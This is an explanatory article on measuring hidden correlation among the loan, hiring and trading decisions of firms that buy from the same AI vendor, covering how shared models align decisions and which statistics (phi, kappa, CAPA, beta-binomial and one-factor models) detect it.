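# Measuring hidden correlation among the decisions of firms that share an AI vendor

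## What is hidden correlation between firms' decisions, and how does a shared AI vendor cause it?

Two firms' decisions are correlated when knowing one firm's decision helps predict the other's. The correlation is hidden when neither firm could detect it from its own records. Financial and employment regulators have begun to worry about hidden correlation because competing lenders, employers and compliance departments often buy their decision models from the same vendor. A shared vendor can lead firms that never communicate to make similar decisions about what to accept, refuse or trade.

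Suppose a person applies to five lenders for a loan in the same month. The lenders have their own staff, application forms and tolerance for risk, but they all buy the same screening service, which scores every applicant. All five refuse the loan, and each lender's files contain one refusal among thousands. The applicant knows about all five refusals but probably not about the shared supplier. The supplier may have all five scores but never learn what the lenders decided.

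Suppose five lenders each refuse 30% of applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the lenders judged independently, about 24 applicants in 10,000 (0.3⁵) would be refused by all five. If they all used the same score with the same cut-off, 3,000 in 10,000 would be. Each lender's own refusal rate is 30% in both cases, so its records would not show the difference. Real markets fall somewhere in between, and lenders would partly agree even without a shared supplier, because an applicant with no income and heavy debts would do badly at five unconnected lenders too.

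### Vendors, foundation models and monoculture

An AI vendor supplies several firms with a model, score or screening service that they use in their decisions. Some vendors train their own models, while others start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that vendors and firms adapt to particular tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting supply chain, in which a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, and a professional user such as a bank applies it. No single party has a complete picture of the system. A bank can therefore depend on the same developer as its competitors without contracting with that developer or even knowing its name.

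A supervisor is a public authority that oversees firms, such as a bank regulator, a central bank or an employment-discrimination agency. Supervisors matter here because they have authority over many of the firms at once.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is with agriculture, where a single pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to include systems that share components, such as training data or a base model. The wider definition is more useful to a supervisor because vendors often tailor their product to each client.

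Monoculture refers to firms' use of the same tools, while correlation refers to how their decisions are related. Either can occur without the other. If a vendor tailors its product heavily to each client, the clients' decisions may seldom agree. Hiring managers at different companies often agreed long before algorithms arrived, because they had similar needs or the same social biases.

### Same people, or same moment

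In this field, "correlation" refers to two patterns that require different data to measure. Same-person correlation means that firms tend to accept or refuse the same individuals. Co-movement over time means that firms tend to tighten, loosen or trade at the same time.

Firms that share an AI vendor can refuse the same people, which is same-person correlation, or change their refusal rates at the same time, which is co-movement. Five lenders that ran one unchanged model for three years would refuse the same people throughout, while their refusal rates stayed flat. If the five lenders instead served separate regions and had no applicants in common, nobody could be refused by all five, but if the vendor recalibrated its score in March, all five would tighten their lending that month. To find same-person correlation, a supervisor has to link each person's outcomes across firms, whereas co-movement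 can show up in each firm's dated totals alone.

The harm from same-person correlation falls on individuals. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the common fear that particular applicants could be locked out of a whole market because the shared algorithm penalizes something in their application. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a job applicant who eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Ifeoma Ajunwa calls this "algorithmic blackballing". A more neutral term is systemic rejection, which means that every firm a person applies to turns them down. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the harm has a threshold, because being refused one job or loan is an ordinary disappointment, but being refused all of them can exclude a person from working life.

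Co-movement mainly threatens the firms and, through them, the economy. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how this could happen in lending. Many firms rely on the same open-source component or data library, and an unknown error in it leads them to misjudge the same risk and misprice their loans. When the error comes to light, several important lenders take losses together and cut back lending. The Bank compares this with the 2008 crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped to inflate a debt bubble. In trading, firms with similar models may build up similar positions, and forced sales in a crisis then deepen one another's losses. Before the current generation of AI, Gensler and Bailey (2020) warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that broad adoption of deep learning could make finance more uniform and more fragile.

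The two patterns can also combine. If a shared model underrates the risk of a certain kind of borrower, all five lenders will accept the same people and take losses at the same time. Those borrowers will have no reason to complain, and a supervisor who counted only refusals would miss the problem.

### How a vendor aligns its clients

A vendor can bring its clients' decisions into line by at least seven routes, several of which may operate at once.

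1. Several clients run the identical model. Two firms then receive the same score for the same person, and give the same answer if they use the same cut-off. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found 42 models of one hiring vendor, pymetrics, in use at more than one company. Different cut-offs weaken the effect less than one might expect, because the refusals nest: anyone whom the most lenient firm refuses, the stricter firms refuse too. Five lenders that refuse 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% of the same applicants would jointly shut out 20% of them, against 0.2% if they judged independently.

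2. Different models use the same stored data about a person. Pymetrics scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. It trained models for particular clients' roles, but it kept each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. One bad afternoon at the games could therefore count against an applicant at other client firms for most of a year.

3. Vendors adapt several models from one base model, whose blind spots may carry over. The evidence on this route is mixed. In the 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, image classifiers with a common foundation model actually shared fewer failures than classifiers that the researchers trained from scratch. The method of adaptation mattered as well: training only a new final layer on top of the base left more failures in common than adjusting the whole model. This route can also cross vendors, since two of them may adapt the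 same base.

4. Models learn from the same training data. The same researchers trained sets of models either on identical records or on separate samples from the same population. Identical records generally produced more shared failures, although not in every run, while the models' error rates were almost the same either way. Pymetrics offers a commercial example. It trained each model to separate a client's current employees from random profiles in its own database, so its clients' models had a common source for half of what they learned from.

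5. Clients keep the vendor's default thresholds and templates. A score becomes a decision only when someone chooses a cut-off. The standard practice at pymetrics was to treat any score below 0.5 as "do not recommend", though some clients preferred finer grades. Similarly, compliance departments that install a vendor's template alert rules unaltered will tend to flag the same transactions, whatever their own customers are like.

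6. An update reaches every client on one day. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' discussion of how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. (The consortium brings together financial firms, technology companies and regulators.) If an update lowers everyone's score slightly, refusals rise at all the clients overnight. Each client sees a jump in its own figures and can easily put it down to a weaker set of applicants. Among the seven routes this one leads most directly to co-movement.

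7. Staff defer to the tool. In many firms a person formally makes the decision, which ought to restore some independence. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that such reviewers will eventually rubber-stamp what the system suggests. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a policy note that draws on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, likewise expect excessive trust to create common exposures as users blindly follow a model's output. Sometimes the volume of work leaves little choice. Positions that used pymetrics drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so a recruiter was unlikely ever to look at an applicant whom the tool did not recommend.

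Tailoring the vendor's model to each firm counteracts most of these routes. At pymetrics, an employer influenced its model mainly by choosing at least 50 of its current staff as examples of success, so two employers with very different staff could end up with quite different models. How much the firms' decisions still agree after tailoring has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from a list of which firms use which vendor.

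### A vendor outage is a different problem

When many firms depend on one vendor, its failure can also disrupt them at the same time. Bommasani and colleagues write that a long interruption at HireVue, whose algorithms over 60% of the Fortune 100 used as of May 2023, could delay hiring at thousands of employers. The Bank of England cites a flawed update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which caused IT failures worldwide in July 2024 and interrupted some banking and payment services.

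An outage at the vendor stops decisions without aligning them. While it lasts, the firms make no judgements or fall back on their own staff, whose judgements may well be more diverse than the tool's. Correlated judgement occurs while the tool is working as the vendor intended. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together national financial authorities, likewise lists third-party dependencies and market correlations as separate vulnerabilities. If every client's fallback is to refuse all applicants until the service returns, their decisions do align during an outage, but that alignment comes from the fallback rule and ends when the service returns.

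According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, contagion from a provider's outage could spread within minutes, whereas correlated errors may spread gradually and "may only become apparent through cross-firm comparison".

Outages and correlated decisions also call for different remedies. A second vendor on standby protects a firm against an outage, but it does little to diversify decisions if both vendors' models are built from similar materials. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members of the same consortium warned in October 2025 that similar models could produce correlated errors even when they come from different vendors. For the same reason, market shares are a poor guide to correlated judgement, though they are quite informative about exposure to an outage.

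### Why firms do not notice

Firms check their models independently of one another. A lender validates a credit score by testing how well it predicted repayment among its own borrowers. Even if the score predicted repayment very well, that doesn't show whether four other lenders refused the same people. In the 2022 training-data experiments, accuracy was practically identical in the settings with more and with fewer shared failures, so even a careful accuracy test would not have distinguished them.

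Bias audits can also miss this correlation. Under US guidelines, the usual test compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups for each job, and a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's can prompt scrutiny. A screening tool could pass this test for every job at every employer and still reject the same people everywhere, if they made up roughly the same share of each group. Pooling employers' records does not solve this by itself. Under the guidance for New York City's Local Law 144, a vendor may give an auditor records from several employers, but the auditor uses them to compare groups' selection rates, which does not require tracking individual applicants across employers.

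Firms may not know enough about their AI tools to suspect that their decisions are correlated with those of other firms. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used. A firm that did suspect a correlation would have little reason to act alone, since it did not cause the correlation by itself and could not remove it by itself.

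The vendor is better placed to measure same-person correlation, because its database may contain one person's scores for many clients. But outsiders seldom see such data. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that most hiring vendors keep theirs "under lock and key". Anyone else has to assemble the records from the firms, and Bommasani and colleagues caution that privacy constraints may make it difficult or impossible to link one person's outcomes across firms.

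## Which statistics show that firms agree more often than chance?

To measure same-person correlation, a supervisor needs a table with one row for each person and one column for each firm. A cell contains 1 if the firm refused the person and 0 if it accepted them. To measure co-movement over time, the supervisor needs a table where each row is a month and a 1 means the firm tightened its lending that month. Most of the formulas below work on either table.

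Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of applicants, and 10,000 people apply to all five. If the lenders decide independently, about three people will be refused by all five (0.2⁵ is 0.032%). Similarly, if each lender independently tightens its standards in 20% of months, all five will tighten in the same month about once every 3,125 months, or 260 years.

### Two firms at a time

Raw agreement is the share of people to whom two firms give the same answer. The two independent lenders from the example agree on 68% of applicants by chance alone, because both refuse 4% and both accept 64%. The chance level rises as refusals become rarer. Two lenders that each refuse 2% agree on 96% of applicants even if they never refuse the same person, so their raw agreement must be between 96% and 100%. Accurate models also agree often by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models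 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

Now suppose that any two of the five lenders both refuse 8.8% of applicants, when chance would produce 4%. Raw agreement rises only from 68% to 77.6%. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros, shows the excess more clearly. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and P₁₂ is the share of people whom both firms refuse, then

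φ = (P₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the example, φ = (0.088 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.3. Phi is 0 when firms decide independently and 1 when their decisions are identical.

Solving for P₁₂ splits the joint refusals into a part due to chance and a part due to correlation:

P₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Under this decomposition, a fall in correlation need not mean fewer joint refusals. If the lenders raised their refusal rates to 40% and φ fell to 0.1, each pair would jointly refuse 18.4% of applicants instead of 8.8%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same decomposition to study language models that make the same mistakes, and they found a mild version of this effect when pairs of models judged whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same one, lowered the correlation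 of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Phi cannot reach 1 if the firms refuse at different rates. Suppose two lenders use the same vendor score, but one sets its cut-off to refuse 20% of applicants and the other 40%. The second lender refuses everyone the first refuses, which is the most overlap their rates allow, yet φ is only 0.61. A supervisor could mistake this for partial independence. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide φ by the highest value that the two rates permit, which gives 1 in this case. The highest value comes from replacing P₁₂ in the formula for φ with the smaller refusal rate.

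Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, starts from raw agreement (A) and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce (E):

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

For the example lenders, kappa is (0.776 − 0.68) / 0.32, which is again 0.3. Kappa equals phi when the two firms have the same refusal rate and is smaller otherwise. For example, the two lenders with the same score and different cut-offs have a kappa of 0.55. Kappa also works for more than two outcomes, such as approving, refusing and referring to a member of staff. For yes-or-no decisions, phi is more useful because it fits into the formulas for larger groups of firms.

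Both measures are unreliable when refusals are rare and the firms have few applicants in common. If two firms share 1,000 applicants and each refuses 2% of them, chance would produce 0.4 joint refusals on average, and each additional joint refusal would raise phi by 0.05.

### Agreement on mistakes

Two lenders may refuse the same person because both correctly judged that the person would not repay. One way to exclude such cases is to look only at mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two language models had both answered wrongly and measured how often the models chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options,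 they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

The rate at which two firms give the same answer when both are wrong is useless for yes-or-no decisions. Two lenders that are both wrong about an applicant must have given the same answer, so the rate is always 100%, whether or not the lenders have anything in common. The statistic works for firms that choose among several outputs, such as risk grades, prices or types of compliance alert.

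For yes-or-no decisions, a supervisor can count how often both firms are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this "joint failure", the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is, from agreement on the same wrong answer. The agreement measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it discards every question the second model got right, and those questions are evidence of independence. A weakness of joint failure is that unrelated models also get hard questions wrong.

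All these measures require knowing the right answer. A lender learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but never whether those it refused would have. For résumés, Kim and colleagues treated human ratings as the right answer and correlated the models' deviations from those ratings. This can overstate the correlation, because if the human misjudges a résumé, every model's deviation includes the human's error.

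Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They show each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong once, so if two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake. The check finds only mistakes that lead a model to contradict itself. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove this for at least 11%.

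### CAPA

Goel and colleagues proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which has the same form as kappa but also uses how confident each model was. For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that two models would match if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. That is the sum, over the possible answers, of one model's probability multiplied by the other's. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

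E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), which accounts for two models choosing different wrong answers. CAPA is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the observed agreement averaged over all questions. It lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 for independent models and positive for models whose mistakes overlap.

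Goel and colleagues compare kappa, error consistency and CAPA using two questions that each have the options A and B. The right answers are A and then B. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while the other gives A 0.7 and 0.6. Both models therefore choose A twice and are right only on the first question. Kappa is 0, because models that always choose A would match by chance anyway. Error consistency, which is kappa applied to whether each answer was right, is 1. CAPA is 0.21, since the observed agreement is 0.61 and the expected agreement is about 0.51.

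CAPA can miss a shared vendor. Suppose two lenders run identical copies of a model that is never more than 60% sure about any applicant and is right 60% of the time. CAPA for the two copies is about 0.04, because two random draws from such an unsure model would often differ. But lenders do not draw their decisions at random, and if both used the same cut-off, they would give every applicant the same answer. CAPA is better suited to comparing models on test questions with known answers than to comparing firms' decisions. Without the probabilities, and with only two possible answers, it reduces to error consistency.

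Goel and colleagues also extended CAPA to larger groups of models by averaging the observed and expected agreement over all pairs. The result is still a pairwise statistic, so it does not measure how often the whole group is wrong at once.

### All the firms at once

The direct way to measure systemic rejection is to count the people who applied to several firms and were rejected by all of them. In their 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues took everyone who had applied to a given number of positions, k, and calculated the share who received no recommendations, one recommendation, and so on up to k. The share with none is the observed rate of systemic rejection.

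They compared this with an independence baseline, which keeps each position's own selection rate but assumes independent decisions. The number of recommendations then follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success. If the selection rates are s₁ to s_k, the probability of no recommendations is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

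The baseline probability of exactly t recommendations is a sum over every possible choice of t positions, where each term multiplies the selection rates of those t positions by the rejection rates of the others. For example, the baseline rate at which firms X, Y and Z all reject the same person is the probability that X would reject one randomly chosen applicant, Y another and Z a third.

The baseline for joint refusals should use each firm's own refusal rate instead of an average. If the five lenders refused 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the baseline would be 0.0225%, not 0.032%. The error can be much larger when people apply to different firms. Suppose half of all applicants go to five strict lenders that each refuse 40%, and the other half go to five lenders that refuse nobody. The average refusal rate is 20%, which gives a baseline of 0.032%. But the strict lenders, acting independently,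 would jointly refuse 1.024% of their own applicants, or 0.512% of everyone. The supervisor would see 16 times as many joint refusals as the baseline predicts, even though the lenders' decisions are uncorrelated. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this by calculating a baseline for each applicant from the positions that person applied to, then averaging these baselines. If refusal rates change over time, the baseline should also use the rates at the time of each application. Otherwise, lenders that become stricter at the same time will appear to be targeting the same people.

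The comparison fails if people apply to the five lenders one at a time and stop once one accepts them. Only people refused by four lenders then reach the fifth, which will refuse 20% of them even if its decisions are independent of the others'. Among people with five applications, the supervisor would therefore find a systemic rejection rate of 20% against a baseline of 0.032%. Counting only the applications a person made before receiving any answer avoids this problem.

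A chi-square goodness-of-fit test can show whether the gap between the observed and baseline distributions is larger than chance would explain, as it was in the pymetrics data. The test needs many people, because a common rule of thumb is that each category should have an expected count of at least five. Meeting that rule for the five lenders takes about 15,600 people who applied to all of them. People with a single application add nothing to the test, and they made up 84% of pymetrics's applicants. A significant result also shows only that the decisions are not independent, and even unconnected firms seldom make independent decisions.

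### From pairs to the whole group

A supervisor may be able to compare firms in pairs but not link everyone's applications across the market. It then needs a model of how the firms' decisions are related to estimate systemic rejection from the pairwise figures, and different models can give very different estimates.

In the beta-binomial model, each person has their own probability of refusal, and the lenders decide independently given that probability. The probabilities vary from person to person according to a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The average refusal rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two lenders is 1/(α + β + 1). A refusal rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3 give α = 0.467 and β = 1.867. The probability that all N lenders refuse is

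α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next lender refuses, given that all the previous ones did. The fractions for the five lenders rise from 20% to 44%, 57%, 65% and 71%, because each refusal is further evidence that the applicant is someone lenders tend to refuse. Their product, 2.3%, is the chance that all five refuse.

Suppose instead that all five lenders copy a single decision for 30% of applicants, which is a refusal 20% of the time, and decide independently for the other 70%. This crudely models lenders that follow a vendor's recommendation in some cases and use their own judgement in the rest. Each lender still refuses 20% of applicants. Any two lenders both refuse 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 8.8% of them, so the pairwise correlation is still 0.3. But all five refuse 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.00032 = 6.0%, which is more than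 two and a half times the beta-binomial figure.

| Number of lenders that refuse the person | Independent | Beta-binomial, φ = 0.3 | Copying, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,277 | 5,189 | 4,694 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 2,064 | 2,867 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 1,244 | 1,434 |
| 3 | 512 | 794 | 358 |
| 4 | 64 | 480 | 45 |
| 5 | 3 | 230 | 602 |

*People per 10,000 applicants, if each lender refuses 20%. Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

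When five lenders copy a shared decision, very few applicants receive exactly four refusals, because four refusals nearly always come from the shared decision, which the fifth lender follows too. A supervisor with the full distribution of refusals per applicant could therefore look for copying by checking whether far more applicants receive five refusals than four. A pairwise correlation doesn't show this pattern.

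The ratio of observed to expected joint refusals also differs between the two cases, at about 72 for the beta-binomial lenders and 188 for the lenders that copy. But the ratio is hard to compare between markets because its maximum depends on the refusal rate. For five lenders that always agree, the ratio is 625 if they refuse 20% of applicants and 16 if they refuse half. It is best to report the ratio alongside the number of additional people affected, which is 227 per 10,000 in the beta-binomial case and 599 in the copying case.

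### The one-factor model

Bank regulators use another model to get from pairs to groups, the one-factor or Vasicek model of loan defaults. Bansal, Goud and Majumdar (2026), in *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model*, set it out as follows. Borrower i defaults if

√ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ ≤ q

Here Y is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow standard normal distributions. The threshold q is set to give the correct overall default rate, and ρ determines how much the common factor matters.

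This applies to refusals by the five lenders if each lender refuses when its own version of the sum falls below q. For same-person correlation, Y is whatever all the lenders see in an applicant, with a new Y for each person. For co-movement, Y is whatever affects all the lenders in a given month.

In this model, ρ is the correlation between the lenders' hidden scores, and it is larger than phi, the correlation between their decisions. A phi of 0.3 at a 20% refusal rate corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.51, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation. With that value, the model predicts that all five lenders will refuse the same 2.5% of applicants, close to the beta-binomial answer. If a supervisor put 0.3 into the formula by mistake, the prediction would be 0.8%, and an actual rate of 2.5% would wrongly look three times too high.

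The one-factor model is particularly useful for co-movement because it can work without personal records. If there are many borrowers, their individual luck averages out, and the default rate in each period depends almost entirely on Y. We can then estimate the correlation from how much that rate varies between periods. Bansal and colleagues do this with the rates at which US banks write off loans. They argue that it is a mistake to treat ρ as constant, as is usual, because correlations tend to rise in downturns, and a constant value can miss much of the clustering when it matters most. A correlation that a supervisor estimates from lenders' decisions in calm years might also understate the clustering in a downturn.

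### The effective number of independent decision-makers

It can be easier to interpret a correlation as a number of firms. If N firms have an average pairwise correlation of ρ (here phi, not the hidden correlation), their effective number is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the five lenders this is 5 / 2.2 = 2.27. The formula comes from survey statistics, where researchers use it because interviewing ten members of one family gives less information than interviewing ten strangers. The share of these five lenders that refuse a random applicant has the same variance as it would with 2.27 independent lenders. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand lenders with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

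In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to co-movement in a simulated market where AI agents manage people's investments. With chatbot providers' current market shares, the agents behaved like about 2.0 independent investors, no matter how many clients they served. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the figure only to 3.5, because different providers' models also tend to agree.

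The effective number depends only on the pairwise correlation, so it is 2.27 both for the beta-binomial lenders and for those that copy, even though copying leads to more than twice as many systemic rejections. Kohli found a similar limitation in the simulated market. When used to forecast extreme bouts of selling, the concentration of providers explained about 0% of the variation and the correlation between agents' views explained about 12%. An index built from the agents' combined trades, market returns and an estimate of how far trades move prices explained 56%.

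### Why pairwise figures are not enough

Pairwise correlations limit the possible rate of systemic rejection but don't determine it. If a supervisor knows only that each of the five lenders refuses 20% of applicants, the share whom all five refuse could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If it also knows that every pairwise correlation is 0.3, the maximum falls to 8.8%, because any two lenders jointly refuse 8.8% of applicants and all five cannot jointly refuse more. The minimum is still zero. For example, exactly four lenders might refuse 14.7% of applicants, exactly one might refuse 41.3%, and none might refuse the rest. The refusal rates and pairwise correlations would be the same, but no applicant would be refused by all five.

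Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point with an even simpler case. In lending terms, three lenders each refuse half of all applicants, and each pair jointly refuses a quarter, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. In one such market, three quarters of the applicants are each refused by exactly two lenders and the rest by none, so no applicant is refused by all three. In another, all three lenders refuse a quarter of the applicants, and exactly one refuses each of the rest. In a third, the lenders are independent, and all three refuse 12.5% of the applicants. No statistic based on pairs could distinguish the three markets.

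Chen also tested how much this matters for real AI models by giving competition mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, or 5.2%. A one-factor model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed model with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs predicted 2.3%. The pairwise predictions were exact by construction for two models and grew steadily worse for larger groups. Chen's explanation, which resembles the copying example, is that all the models fail together on a few problems and pairwise correlations give too little weight to such events.

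An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the correlation between right and wrong answers (0.53) where the model required the hidden correlation (0.78). This made joint failures appear 32 times as common as the model predicted, instead of about 2.5 times.

With only 17 failures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The format of the questions also made a large difference. At least one model answered each of Chen's 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly, but when the same kind of question was asked without options, all 18 participating models failed on 10 out of 79. A loan decision has only two possible answers, so the size of Chen's gap may not carry over to lending. And since the models came from many providers, the joint failures probably had more to do with the difficulty of the problems than with a shared vendor. The mathematical point still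 applies to lending. A supervisor that wants to know how many people are refused everywhere has to count them or rely on an assumption about the joint distribution that pairwise data cannot test.

### What each statistic requires

| Statistic | Data required | Pattern it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two firms' decisions on the same people or in the same months | Either | Refusals are rare |
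| Phi and kappa | The same | Either | Firms' refusal rates differ, or joint refusals are few |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Identical cases with known answers and at least three options | Same-person | There are only two possible answers |
| CAPA | Identical cases with known answers, ideally with each model's probabilities | Same-person | Models are unsure but firms apply fixed cut-offs |
| Systemic rejection against the baseline | Each person's outcomes, linked across firms | Same-person | People stop applying once accepted |
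| Beta-binomial model | The number of applications and refusals for each person, or a pairwise correlation | Same-person | Firms copy one decision |
| One-factor model | Dated totals, or pairwise correlations | Either | Correlation rises under stress |
| Effective number | The average pairwise correlation | Either | The question is about joint extremes |

Co-movement is easier to measure, but it provides far fewer observations. Ten thousand applicants provide 10,000 rows, while three years of monthly totals provide 36. With 36 rows, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.57, so a supervisor could not rule out that the firms were independent. The supervisor should also correlate monthly changes in refusal rates rather than the rates themselves, because two rates that both drift upwards for years will be highly correlated even if the lenders have nothing to do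 with each other. Weekly or daily totals provide more rows, but they help only if the firms' decisions change that often.

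## How can a vendor's effect be told apart from other reasons for agreement?

When two firms refuse the same people more often than the independence baseline predicts, a shared vendor is only one possible explanation. The firms may have separately noticed the same things about the applicants.

Suppose two lenders assess the same 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom are high-risk. The lenders share no vendor and decide independently. Each refuses a high-risk applicant with probability 0.8 and anyone else with probability 0.133, so each refuses 800 high-risk applicants and 1,200 others, or 20% of the total. Both lenders refuse 640 of the high-risk applicants (1,000 × 0.8²) and 160 of the others (9,000 × 0.133²). That makes 800 joint refusals, or 8% of applicants, compared with a baseline of 4% for two lenders that each refuse 20%, and phi is 0.25.

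Now suppose that two other lenders ignore risk altogether and behave like the copying lenders described earlier, except that they follow the vendor's recommendation for a quarter of applicants instead of 30%. Each still refuses 20% overall, and both refuse 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 8%. In either market, a supervisor would count 800 people whom both lenders refuse, 2,400 whom one refuses and 6,800 whom neither refuses. No statistic that uses only the lenders' decisions can tell the two markets apart, but a supervisor that knows who is high-risk can:

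| | Lenders that see the same risk | Lenders that copy a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Phi among all applicants | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Phi among high-risk applicants | 0 | 0.25 |
| Phi among other applicants | 0 | 0.25 |

The general rule is the law of total covariance. Let D₁ and D₂ be 1 when each lender refuses, let x be what the supervisor knows about an applicant, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the lenders' refusal rates for applicants of that kind. Then

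Cov(D₁, D₂) = average of Cov(D₁, D₂ | x) + Cov(p₁(x), p₂(x))

The second term is the agreement that arises because the lenders refuse the same kinds of applicant more often. In the first market it is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.133)² = 0.04, which accounts for all of the excess. In the second market it is zero because refusal rates do not depend on risk, so all of the excess is in the first term.

A vendor's effect is the difference between the actual correlation among the firms' decisions and the correlation there would have been without the shared vendor. Nobody can observe the second correlation, so a supervisor has to estimate it by comparing applicants, firms, dates or versions of a model. Each of these comparisons can go wrong in a different way.

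### Comparing applicants of similar risk

The most direct approach is to remove the agreement that applicants' risk explains and measure what is left. The supervisor fits a separate model for each firm, because firms weigh the same factors differently, to predict its decisions from risk factors such as income and debts. It then subtracts the predicted refusal probability from each actual decision (1 for refusal, 0 for approval) and correlates these residuals across firms. The supervisor should calculate the residuals on cases that it did not use for fitting, since a model can fit the quirks of its own data too closely.

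Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used this method on seven language models acting as traders. Each model responded five times to each of 64 scenarios. The researchers predicted each model's average trade from the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. The residuals were correlated enough that averaging any number of such models could not cut the variance below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021 and about the same as averaging two independent models.

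The scenarios also differed in price momentum, volatility and analysts' views. Since the prediction used only the price gap, the residuals included any response the models shared to those other features, whether sensible or not. The method assumes that the supervisor has measured every legitimate reason for agreement, so the effect of any omitted reason will look like a vendor's effect.

Suppose the supervisor's data identify only half of the high-risk applicants in the first lending market. Among the 9,500 applicants without a high-risk flag, each lender refuses 16.8% and both refuse 5.1%, compared with the 2.8% expected if their decisions were independent. Phi in this group is 0.16, even though the lenders have no vendor.

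The opposite mistake is to control for too much. A vendor's score is usually calculated from the applicant's data. If the supervisor's model includes all of that data and is flexible enough to reproduce the score, it will predict both clients' decisions almost perfectly and leave almost no residuals to correlate. Two lenders running the same model would then appear to decide independently. Using the vendor's own score as a risk factor has the same effect. The supervisor therefore has to decide which reasons for agreement are legitimate and measure them independently of the vendor.

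Later outcomes offer such a measure. A supervisor could look only at people who turned out to be good borrowers and check whether firms had wrongly refused the same ones. But outcomes are unknown for people whom every firm refused, and they partly reflect luck. If half of the high-risk applicants and 95% of the others would have repaid, phi among those good borrowers would again be 0.16 in the market without a vendor, because both lenders had reason to be wary of the 500 who were high-risk.

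### Comparing pairs of firms

Another approach is to calculate the correlation for every pair of firms and ask whether pairs with a common vendor have higher correlations than other pairs. This is usually a regression:

φᵢⱼ = a + b × (1 if firms i and j share a vendor) + c × (similarity of i and j) + error

Here b estimates the vendor's effect. The estimate is valid only if the similarity measures capture every other reason some pairs agree more than others.

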